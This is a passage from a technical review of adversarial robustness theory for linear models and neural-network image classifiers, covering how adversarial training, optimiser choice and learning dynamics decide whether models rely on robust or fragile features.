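While the weights are small, the divisor is close to 2 for every example. With ε = 0.06, each step changes a positive weak weight by about (η/2)(0.03 − 0.06) = −0.015η and the weight on x₁ by about (η/2)(0.4 − 0.06) = 0.17η, so the weak weights return to zero while the strong one keeps growing. With ε = 0.02, the changes are about 0.005η and 0.19η, so the weak features keep their weight.

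Weak weights that drop below zero immediately rise again, because the push on a negative weight is 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09, so they keep oscillating around zero. With η = 0.01, they start at 0.00015, fall to almost exactly zero, jump to 0.00045 and come down again over three steps. Jumps of this size don't affect the final classifier's predictions. With η = 0.1, a jump late in training can take each weak weight to about 0.004, which cuts accuracy under attack from 70% to about 8% until the next steps bring the weights down.

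The same push removes weight that comes from chance correlations. In a sample of 10,000 examples, these correlations are typically about 0.01, well below an ε of 0.06.

With unlimited data and small steps, training converges. The attack lowers the mean shift of each weak feature from μ to μ − ε, so the best weight on it falls from 2μ to about 2(μ − ε), or to zero if ε is larger than μ. The table uses the same attack size for training and testing:

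| Attack size ε | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 99.6% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.2% |

Against the two weaker attacks, adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy but adds little robustness. Robustness improves substantially only once ε exceeds the mean shift and the model stops using the weak features, which also greatly reduces clean accuracy. Most of this drop occurs between ε = 0.025 and ε = 0.03, where clean accuracy falls from 99.6% to 70%.

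### Soft-thresholding

The robust weights that Scetbon and Dohmatob give for regression with uncorrelated features come from a similar threshold. These weights minimise s + ε‖w‖₁, where s is the root of the clean squared error. Moving a weight wⱼ towards its true value w*ⱼ lowers s at the rate λⱼ|w*ⱼ − wⱼ|/s, where λⱼ is the feature's variance, and raises the other term at the rate ε. The two balance when the weight is εs/λⱼ short of its true value, so

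size of wⱼ = |w*ⱼ| − εs/λⱼ, or zero if this is negative

This operation is called soft-thresholding. (Scetbon and Dohmatob describe the strong weights as boosted, but by their own formula those weights shrink too.)

Ordinary L1 regularisation, which adds α‖w‖₁ to the squared loss, gives the same formula with α in place of εs, but α is fixed, whereas εs depends on how well the whole model fits. In the earlier example, the wide and narrow coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01 and true weights 1 and 10. An L1 penalty shrinks both weights gradually as α increases. At α = 0.05 they are 0.95 and 5, and the narrow weight reaches zero at α = 0.1.

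The attack instead either leaves the narrow weight unchanged or removes it entirely. For any ε below 0.0995, the true weights are optimal, because a model without errors has s = 0 and so a threshold of zero. Just above 0.0995, the narrow weight drops from 10 to 0. Without the narrow coordinate, s is about 1, which makes the threshold high enough to exclude that coordinate. At ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.80 and 0. This jump requires noiseless labels. With noisy labels, the error never reaches zero, so every weight shrinks at least slightly.

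In classification, an L1 penalty subtracts a constant α from the push on each positive weight, while the push from the data fades as the model becomes confident. A feature that gains weight early can therefore lose it later. In adversarial training, the attack's contribution fades at the same rate as the data's, so whether a feature gains or loses weight depends mainly on whether μ exceeds ε. If some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack, the adversarially trained weights grow without limit, whereas an L1 penalty would keep them bounded.

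### The data's geometry and the attacker's

Ilyas and colleagues study L2 attacks in a model of two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The learner estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood and predicts the class that makes the input more likely. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its class mean divided by its variance.

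This classifier measures distance relative to the data's standard deviation in each direction. A change of 0.1 is negligible along a direction with standard deviation 1 and large along one with standard deviation 0.1. Both changes have the same L2 norm, which is what limits an L2 attacker. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch between the two measures of distance.

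Their theorem charges the attacker a price C for the size of the perturbation, with no fixed limit. The rise in loss is then a sum over directions, and a direction with variance v contributes an amount proportional to

(Cv / (Cv − 1))² − 1

For a given total variance, the rise is smallest when all directions have equal variance. With C = 20, for example, two directions of variance 1 contribute a total of 0.22, while directions of variance 1.9 and 0.1 contribute a total of 3.05.

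The class means don't appear in this formula, so a direction unrelated to the label counts as much as an informative one. The theorem therefore measures how unlikely an attacked input becomes under its own class, not how often the attacker causes an error.

Their second theorem is more informative about training. Under an L2 attack, adversarial training learns the true means but replaces each variance v with

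v/2 + k + √(kv + v²/4)

where k is zero without an attack and grows with ε. (The result holds for small enough attacks and for a slightly simplified problem that becomes exact in high dimensions.) Suppose that a wide coordinate has class means ±1 and variance 1, and a narrow one has class means ±0.1 and variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights 1 and 10. With k = 0.1, chosen for illustration, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137 and the weights are 0.84 and 0.73. Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, while accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.2 rises from 50% to 79%.

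For large k, the learned variances would become nearly equal and the weights would point along the line between the class means. This direction is the most robust if only the attacker's geometry matters. At k = 0.1, the angle between the weights and that line has already fallen from 79° to 35°. Ilyas and colleagues offer this alignment as an explanation of why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. They regard adversarial training as imposing a preference among features that doesn't come from the data alone.

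### Where adversarial training ends

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang et al., 2020) proves a version of the maximum-margin theorem for adversarial training. If some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector, in L2 norm, that gives every example a score of at least 1 under attack.

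*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent problem, credited to Li and colleagues. The problem is to minimise ‖w‖₂, which comes from gradient descent, plus a multiple of ‖w‖₁, which comes from the attack, while requiring only that the clean scores be at least 1. The multiple grows with ε. The attacker's geometry is again combined with another, in this case the algorithm's.

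With a single training example, Feng and Paudice show that the limiting direction is the example itself after soft-thresholding at ε. This can be applied to the earlier points v and −v, where v is a 1 followed by 900 entries of 0.1:

| Attack size in training | Direction of the weights | L2 attack withstood | L∞ attack withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, then 900 × 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.95, then 900 × 0.05 | 3.07 | 0.12 |
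| 0.09 | 0.91, then 900 × 0.01 | 1.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 or more, but below 1 | 1, then 900 × 0 | 1 | 1 |

Clean accuracy is perfect in every row. On these data, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero moves only along v, so it cannot reach the solution in the last row with any learning rate or stopping time. Training against an attack slightly weaker than 0.1 gives only a small part of the benefit.

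According to Feng and Paudice, the proof by Li and colleagues requires a learning rate of order e^(−c√d) or smaller, where d is the number of features and c is a constant. If c is 1, the limit for 10,000 features is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Feng and Paudice proved that any constant learning rate leads to the same direction. They also improved the bound on the error in direction after t steps from 1/√(ln t) to ln ln t / ln t.

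The new rate cannot be improved in general, as shown by an example with the points (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both with label +1, and ε = ¼. The limiting direction is (1, 0). The first point stops changing the second weight once that weight is positive, because the point's second coordinate equals ε. The other point keeps increasing the weight, but by less and less. With a learning rate of 1, the weights after a million steps are roughly 45 and 9, and after 10¹² steps the second is still about an eighth of the first. The slow convergence does little harm here, since the classifier after a million steps withstands an L∞ attack of 0.46, compared with 0.50 in the limit.

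### A loss that keeps rising

Convergence of the direction doesn't mean that training runs smoothly. Small weights that hover around zero can make the loss very large, because they all change sign together. Consider one training input with label +1, a 2 followed by 10,000 entries of 0.01, and an attack of 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, ordinary training lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.08 in one step. Adversarial training gives:

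| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked loss | 0.69 | 2.7 | 81 | 19 | 52 | 30 | 23 | 41 | 0.002 |

The second step moves every small weight from 0.005 to −0.079. The L1 norm jumps from 51 to 791, so the attack lowers the score by 79. The large weight grows by about 1.9 per step, and by step 8 it outweighs the rest. A lower learning rate shrinks the jumps but slows the large weight's growth equally. At η = 0.01, the loss after eight steps is 0.66, barely below its starting value.

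For any attack size below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct an input of this kind on which the adversarial loss after T steps is provably still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the learning rate. In ordinary training, by contrast, a suitably large learning rate reduces the loss like 1/T² on data with a given margin. The adversarial loss eventually falls on each fixed data set, at a rate of about 1/t, but no single bound covers all data sets. The construction is extreme, as it needs 1.6 billion small coordinates for T = 100.

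On the same data, the loss also increases infinitely often, though these increases must shrink over time because the loss still tends to zero. A rising adversarial loss therefore isn't a reliable sign that the learning rate is too high or that training has failed.

Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in neural networks. For squared loss in a linear model, training is stable only if sharpness stays below 2/η. In ordinary full-batch training, a network's sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then oscillate around it, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

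Four kinds of network, from a simple fully connected one to a vision transformer, were trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Under adversarial training, sharpness rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend, ending well below 2/η. This happened with both L∞ and L2 attacks, with two ways of computing the attack, and on a second data set, which contains images of house numbers. Training with small random perturbations instead produced nearly the same pattern as ordinary training, so the change isn't simply due to inputs that differ at every step.

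A model with two parameters, a and b, suggests a reason. Its prediction is (a + δ)b, where the attacker chooses δ with |δ| ≤ ε, and the target is zero. Without an attack, any point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a solution, and for suitable starting values training ends near a = 0 with a large b and a sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With an attack, only points with b = 0 are solutions, and Feng and Paudice prove that the final sharpness is at most of order η + ε².

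These results provide little evidence about robustness itself. The experiments were designed to compare sharpness rather than accuracy under attack, and they used small data sets and attacks of at most 4/255 per pixel, half the usual size. The sharpness measure also holds the perturbed inputs fixed, so it would miss the jump in loss in the linear example above, which occurs because the attack reverses direction when the weights change sign.

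### Retraining fully against each attack

Adversarial training with gradient descent takes one small step before the attacker responds. Another version computes an attack, trains a new model to convergence on the attacked data, and repeats. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this second version may never converge, even for a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features.

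In the Tsipras model with p = 0.7 and ε = 0.06, repeatedly retraining on attacked inputs makes the weak features' weights alternate in sign. The attack on the ordinary classifier moves each weak feature's mean shift from 0.03 to −0.03, and a model trained on those inputs gives every weak feature a weight of about −0.06. The attack on that model moves the mean shift from 0.03 to 0.09, and the next model's weights are about 0.18. The following attack moves the mean shift back to −0.03, and the cycle repeats. The models with negative weights classify only about 0.2% of clean inputs correctly, and the models with positive weights have about the same accuracy under attack.

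Balcan and colleagues also prove that the game has exactly one outcome in which neither side can gain by changing strategy, and that the classifier in this outcome is robust. In this example, the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly 0.03, which removes all its information about the label, and the classifier uses only x₁. The alternating procedure never reaches this outcome because the attacker always uses the full 0.06 against the current model. Small gradient steps avoid the problem by keeping the swings proportional to the learning rate.

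### Robustness on new inputs

Perfect accuracy on attacked training examples doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on attacked test examples. Tsilivis and colleagues call the difference between training and test accuracy under attack the robust generalisation gap, and they argue that the implicit bias of gradient descent can widen it.

The result of Li and colleagues extends to steepest descent in other norms, for the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. Adversarial training with coordinate descent ends at the weights with the smallest L1 norm that give every example a score of at least 1 under attack, while gradient descent ends at those with the smallest L2 norm. The bounds on test error contain a term for the attack. For an L∞ attack, this term is proportional to ε times the L1 norm of the true weights if the learner keeps the L1 norm small, and to ε√d times their L2 norm if it keeps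 the L2 norm small. If 4 of 512 true weights equal 1 and the rest are zero, the two terms are 4ε and about 45ε, which favours coordinate descent. If all 512 weights equal 1, both terms are 512ε.

To test this, Tsilivis and colleagues drew inputs with 512 coordinates and a vector of true weights from standard normal distributions. They labelled each input by the sign of its dot product with the true weights. For each training set, they ran coordinate descent without an attack to find the largest L∞ attack that some linear classifier could withstand on every training example. They then trained models against weaker attacks, starting each run from zero weights and stopping at the same training loss. They tested each model on 262,144 new inputs under the attack used to train it.

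Without an attack in training or testing, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. With adversarial training and few training examples, the gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. Gradient descent on a diagonal linear network with small starting values, which like coordinate descent favours a small L1 norm, did much better than gradient descent on the plain linear model. The two models can represent the same classifiers, so the difference must come from training.

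The size of this effect is good evidence that the optimiser matters, but the bounds don't explain its size. The true weights in this experiment are all similarly important, and in that case the bounds predict roughly equal performance. Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge that coordinate descent did better than their theory suggested.

Gradient descent could still have a smaller gap under attack than coordinate descent when most input coordinates were zero but the true weights were not. The choice of optimiser also stops mattering as the training attack approaches the largest that any linear classifier can withstand, because at that size every classifier that gets all the attacked training examples right is equally good by any of the margins.

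Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy, even when the optimiser suits the attack. On the same normal data, with a training attack half the largest possible size, coordinate descent had the smaller gap under attack, but gradient descent had the smaller one on clean inputs. The drop in clean accuracy depends on the data. In the Tsipras model with p = 0.7 and an attack of 0.06, it is 30 points. With p = 1, training against the same attack in small steps leads to a classifier that relies on x₁ and is right on every input, attacked or not. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which standard losses lead to an accurate but fragile classifier and only adversarial training finds the one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

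## Does the account hold in neural networks?

Most neural networks that classify images end in a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies those numbers by weights and adds up the results. Ilyas and colleagues treat these numbers as the network's features, so their definitions carry over from the linear case. But a network also learns how to compute its features, so nobody can delete a fragile feature from the data directly.

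### Training images without the fragile features

If non-robust features in the data cause the fragility, ordinary training on data without them should give a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by rebuilding every training image. They first trained a network adversarially against L2 attacks of size 0.5. Then, for each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps, until the robust network computed nearly the same features for both. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it matched. Features that the robust network ignores should keep their values from the random image, and those values are unrelated to the new label.

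As a control, they rebuilt the images again using the features of an ordinary network. The results on unmodified test images, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
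| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%. Some robustness remains under stronger attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured 18.9% accuracy at ε = 0.5 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of such attacks. But the rebuilt images recover less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training gives at that attack size.

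The Tsipras model with p = 0.7 suggests one reason for the shortfall. A robust classifier in this model uses only x₁, so data rebuilt from that classifier would keep x₁ and fill the 10,000 weak features with values unrelated to the label. With unlimited data, ordinary training would put no weight on the weak features. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, chance correlations would still give them weights with an L1 norm of about 36 after one step, against a weight of 0.4 on x₁. An L∞ attack of 0.06 would lower the score by about 2.1, far more than x₁ contributes. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues find that robustness is lower on new rebuilt images than on the rebuilt images used for training. They attribute the rest of the shortfall to differences between rebuilt and ordinary images.

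### Learning from the perturbations alone

The relabelling experiment tests the opposite case. Each training image is perturbed slightly towards a new class and given that class's label, so nearly every label looks wrong to a person. Networks trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule chose them, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

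A linear model can do the same. In the Tsipras model, an attack of 0.06 moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03 times the old label to 0.03 times the new one, while x₁ still mostly matches the old label. The first gradient step on the relabelled data gives weights of −0.34 on x₁ and 0.03 on each weak feature. This classifier gives x₁ the wrong sign but still classifies 99.8% of clean inputs correctly. The networks were much less accurate, so either their robust features must have had more influence on their predictions, or the perturbations carried only part of the non-robust signal.

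Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This result would be expected if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks use the same fragile features.

### Perturbations that carry no lesson

Some perturbations fool a network without teaching another one anything. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that every step pushed the target network towards the new class while keeping ten other networks on the true class. He then tried the perturbed images on freshly trained networks, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule (all figures in per cent):

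| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a new network | Ordinary test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| L∞, Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| L2, standard | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The 2.5% is below chance because the new network learned to match the visible content of the images with the wrong labels. It put 75.9% of ordinary test images in the class that the relabelling rule assigns to them.

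The two sets of experiments are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues show that some adversarial perturbations contain information that predicts the class on ordinary images, and Nakkiran shows that others contain almost none. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they claimed only that some perturbations contain this information, and that removing every network-specific flaw would leave the fragile features in place. Linear models have such flaws too. In the examples of Suggala and colleagues, the random starting weights that remain after training differ from one run to the next, so an attack on them would fool only one model.

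The share of each kind depends on the attack size. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* attacks one network and measures how far the same perturbation moves the outputs of four others, trained from different random starting weights, towards the new class. If those outputs move less than a tenth as far as they would between ordinary images of the two classes, the perturbation is probably a flaw of the attacked network. By this measure, flaws account for 64% of successful L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual test size. This measure may undercount flaws, because all five networks were trained on the same images and any accidental correlation in those images could affect the outputs of all five.

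A network trained on the rebuilt images had 2.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. This test is much harsher than the L2 attack of 0.5, because an L∞ attack of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. Over 90% of the successful attacks also changed the other networks' outputs, so the network seems to have learned fragile features again from images meant to exclude them. The paper's explanation is that a robust feature can be made of many fragile ones, which a second network can separate.

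Nakkiran adds a data set with no fragile signal. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from noise of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that averages the pixels withstands any L∞ attack up to 0.9. Nakkiran also trained a deep network on 10,000 images. It was robust after one pass over the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, an attack of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test image.

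This is the noisy-label mechanism from the section on early stopping, and least squares reproduces it. Each image has 3,072 numbers with noise variance 0.0033, and the wrong labels act as label noise with variance 0.36. The formula of Ali and colleagues gives each noise weight a typical size of √(0.36/(10,000 × 0.0033)) = 0.10 at convergence, so the L1 norm is about 255. The score is about 0.8, so an attack of 0.003 cancels it. The deep network, trained with Adam, became fragile within about 1,600 steps, but plain gradient descent on the linear model would need over 400,000 to learn those weights. This is because the direction shared by all pixels has a variance of 3,072, which limits the learning rate.

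### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels. One method trains a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images.

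On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio over all methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features reached 0.65 with ordinary supervised training. With the copy-matching method, they reached only 0.07, while robust features reached 0.78. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not real features of the images.

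The conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Principal component analysis, the simplest linear method that learns without labels, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Given the wide and narrow coordinates from the early-stopping example, it would keep the wide one and drop the narrow one, although both predict the label equally well. A method that learns without labels can therefore miss a feature that is real and useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The results do show that non-robust features make up little of what these methods pick out in an image.

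Robustness did not carry over between methods either. After copy-matching on images rebuilt from a robust network, accuracy under an L∞ attack of 4/255 was 0.23%.

### Many weak patches against a few strong ones

The experiments show that networks use fragile features but not why gradient descent learns them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves why this happens in a simplified image classifier. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as an ear, with size α. Many contain a weak feature, such as a faint texture, with size β. All patches contain noise. An L∞ attacker can erase the weak feature from every patch but can hardly change the strong one.

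The network has one hidden layer of filters, and each filter looks at every patch. Its response is zero for negative inputs, proportional to the cube of small positive inputs, and linear for large ones. Write A for a filter's weight on the strong feature and B for its weight on the weak one. While both are small,

speed of A ∝ A² × (sum of α³ over the strong patches)
speed of B ∝ B² × (sum of β³ over the weak patches)

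In the simulation, each image has one strong patch of size 2 and 15 weak patches of size 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. B, the weight on the weak feature, therefore grows faster than A, and its lead widens because each weight grows faster as it gets larger. If A and B start equal, A has reached only 15/7, or about 2.1, times its starting value by the time B becomes large. Soon afterwards the network fits the training data, so the gradients shrink and A stays small.

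Li and Li prove that standard training then produces a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero accuracy under attack. A network that used only the strong features would be just as accurate on clean data and would withstand the attack, so the fragility here comes from training.

Weak features also pool in the linear model, but the cubic response and the shared filter change the outcome here. In a linear model with perfectly redundant features, copies a tenth the size of the strong feature outweigh it once there are more than 100, and the strong feature still contributes its share of the score. With the cubic response, it takes more than 1,000 copies, but past that point the weak feature contributes almost all of the score. Growth also feeds on itself in diagonal linear networks, where it favoured the single large coordinate because each coordinate has its own weight. Here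 it favours the weak feature because all the patches share one filter, so 15 weak patches push the same weight.

The result depends on the L∞ limit, as the Tsipras model does. In the simulation, erasing the weak feature from all 15 patches takes a perturbation of L2 length √15 ≈ 3.9, while erasing the strong one takes a length of 2. The weak feature takes more L2 length to erase whenever its patches are smaller but have the larger sum of cubes, because they must then also have the larger sum of squares. An attacker with a limit on total L2 length would therefore find the "robust" feature easier to remove.

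Adversarial training goes through two phases in this model. The attack is a single gradient step on the input, so it has little effect while the weights are small, and the network first learns the weak feature as usual. Once B is large enough, the attack erases the weak feature and B stops growing. The attack removes only part of the strong feature, so A continues to grow and eventually dominates. The outcome again depends on how the size of the feature compares with ε, but in a linear model under an exact attack, this comparison matters from the second step on. In the simulation, accuracy under attack stayed at zero until about pass 150.

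Li and Li report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. During standard training, the networks classified images built from non-robust features much better than images built from robust ones, and adversarial training reversed this. The test is partly circular, though. The non-robust images came from a standard network's features, so another standard network should classify them well.

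### Averaging where a network could separate

For L2 attacks, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the largest possible margin, so Shah and colleagues doubted that linear theory could explain fragile networks. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that is fragile to L2 attacks because it behaves too much like a linear model.

The data form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, and each cluster belongs to the positive or the negative class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Half of the units push the network's output toward the positive class and half push it toward the negative class. A robust network would have a separate unit for each cluster, with a threshold high enough that the unit outputs zero on every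 other cluster.

Li, Pan and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights instead makes every positive unit point along the average of all the positive centres, and every negative unit along the average of the negative ones. The network then classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but an attacker can fool it by subtracting a little of every positive centre and adding a little of every negative one.

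The paper's experiments use k = 10 and d = 3,072. If noise is ignored and each class has five clusters, an input at a positive centre has a score of 1 after scaling. A perturbation of length t in the attacker's direction lowers the positive units' response by 5t/√(kd) and raises the negative units' response by the same amount, so the score reaches zero at t = √(d/k) = 17.5. The centres are √(2d) = 78.4 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands perturbations of length up to 39.2. This is larger by a factor of √(k/2), which is 2.2 for 10 clusters and 22 for 1,000.

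A linear model would get the same averaged weights from its first gradient step, and √(d/k) is also the largest L2 margin any linear classifier can have on these centres. So the linear theory correctly describes the solution the network learns, and the network is fragile because a better nonlinear solution exists but training does not find it.

More detailed labels fix this. If the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, each unit aligns with a single centre, and the two-class predictions derived from it withstand attacks of order √d. The labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, since the paper constructs a fragile network that also predicts every cluster correctly. The robustness also depends on gradient descent, which does not converge to that fragile network.

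The theorem assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which is far from the experimental settings, so the experiments matter. Li, Pan and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. For each data set, they trained one deep network on the two groups and another on all ten classes, then compared them on the two-group task under L2 attacks. The network trained on ten classes was more robust on both data sets. When they retrained only the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network, two-group training gave weights that pointed about equally towards all five classes of a group, while ten-class training gave weights that each pointed towards one class. This fits the theory well, although ten labels also carry more information than two, which might improve robustness in other ways.

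### A margin that does not measure distance

Clusters are not essential to this kind of failure. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove a similar result from the network version of the maximum-margin theorem. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, gradient flow on logistic loss that fits the training data approaches a solution of a margin problem. The problem is to keep the network's weights short while giving every training point a score of at least 1. (The solution may be only a stationary point, not the true minimum.)

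Short weights and a large distance to the boundary are equivalent in a linear model but can conflict in a network. Suppose there are d training points, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to √d, half of them positive and half negative, and each point has its own unit. In one network, unit j has weight 2/√d on coordinate j and a threshold of 1, so it responds only to its own point. In another, unit j has weight 1/√d and no threshold. Both networks give every point a score of 1 for its true label, but the second has shorter weights, so maximizing the margin favors it.

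But without thresholds, every point lies exactly on the boundary where every other unit switches on. For d = 10,000, an attacker can change a point's score from 1 to −1 by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates of the opposite class, a perturbation of length 2.8. The network with thresholds withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

The general theorem covers training points that have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. It shows that one perturbation, added to one class and subtracted from the other, flips the predicted class of every training point. With m training points, the perturbation's length is of order √(d/m). It points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which is again the direction of a linear model's first gradient step. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on any network of this kind that training could produce, whatever its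 width.

Vardi and colleagues could prove this only for small data sets, which for random points means on the order of √d points, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random points, at least 92% had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a single short perturbation flipped all of those. The labels were also random, and both the theorem and the experiments concern training points, so they don't show how robust such a network is on new inputs.

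Even when the boundary with the largest margin is also the one farthest from the training points, training can take a long time to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with one input coordinate and two ReLU units, trained on points at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. They prove that gradient descent on the exponential loss approaches this boundary from almost any starting weights that already classify both points correctly, but the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t.

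This is the logarithmic rate of linear models, and it was not obvious that it would carry over. The units have trainable thresholds, which could in principle shift the boundary quickly even while the weights grow slowly. For small steps and starting weights of 3 and −1 with zero thresholds, their update rules give:

| Effective time | Position of the boundary | Attack withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
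| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 10⁶ | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 10¹² | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The network starts with the best boundary, and training first makes it worse. Reaching 0.99 would take an effective time of more than 10⁴².

Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow. This is true of the last few per cent, but the network in the table always withstands at least 86% of the best possible attack. The two-point linear example with 10,000 weak coordinates behaved the same way against L2 attacks. Its serious losses came from L∞ attacks, which are the same as L2 attacks when there is only one coordinate.

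### What networks learn first

The very wide networks that Tsilivis and Kempe studied mostly learn robust features first, as linear models do under L2 attacks. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves part of this observation, that the features at the top of the spectrum are more robust.

Ordinary convolutional networks show signs of the same order. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacked networks at successive stages of training. The perturbations that fooled them were at first relatively large and made up of smooth, large-scale patterns, then became smaller and more fine-grained as training continued. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang et al., 2026) calls the loss of such early robustness in a network's first layers "robustness fading".

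Li and Li's model seems to contradict this, since the fragile feature is learned first there and the robust one may never be learned. Accounting for the attack norm largely resolves the disagreement. The weak feature in their model is learned first because it appears in so many patches, which also makes it the harder of the two for an L2 attacker to erase. The pooled direction in the Tsipras model is likewise learned early, robust to L2 attacks and fragile to L∞ attacks. The rule that robust features are learned first is therefore reasonable for L2 attacks but poor for L∞ attacks, at least where many weak features agree.

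Noisy labels are a separate reason to stop early. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the network was robust even to L∞ attacks early in training, because the only useful signal was strong and everything the network learned later was noise.

### Learning rate and flat solutions

The evidence on learning rates in networks is mostly indirect. Ilyas and colleagues chose their learning rates by grid search, and Ma and colleagues tuned theirs for validation accuracy before comparing SGD with Adam, so neither study isolates the effect of the rate. In the two-unit network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the rate matters mainly through effective time, as long as the steps are small. Raising the rate tenfold for the same number of steps, from an effective time of 1,000 to 10,000, increases the largest attack the network withstands only from 0.89 to 0.91.

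In deep networks, a large learning rate might also act through sharpness, since training at the edge of stability ends in a flatter solution when the rate is larger. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures the effect of flatness on robustness using sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. On CIFAR-10, this method raised accuracy under an L∞ attack of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and at 3/255 from 3.7% to 7.5%. At 5/255, accuracy was 0.7% with or without it.

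The gain came from removing flaws specific to one network. To change the features that networks share, an attacker needed an average L∞ perturbation of 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. If a large learning rate works in the same way, it should help against very weak attacks but leave the fragile features unchanged. That is a guess, because the flatness it produces may differ from the flatness that the method seeks directly.

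### Easily available features

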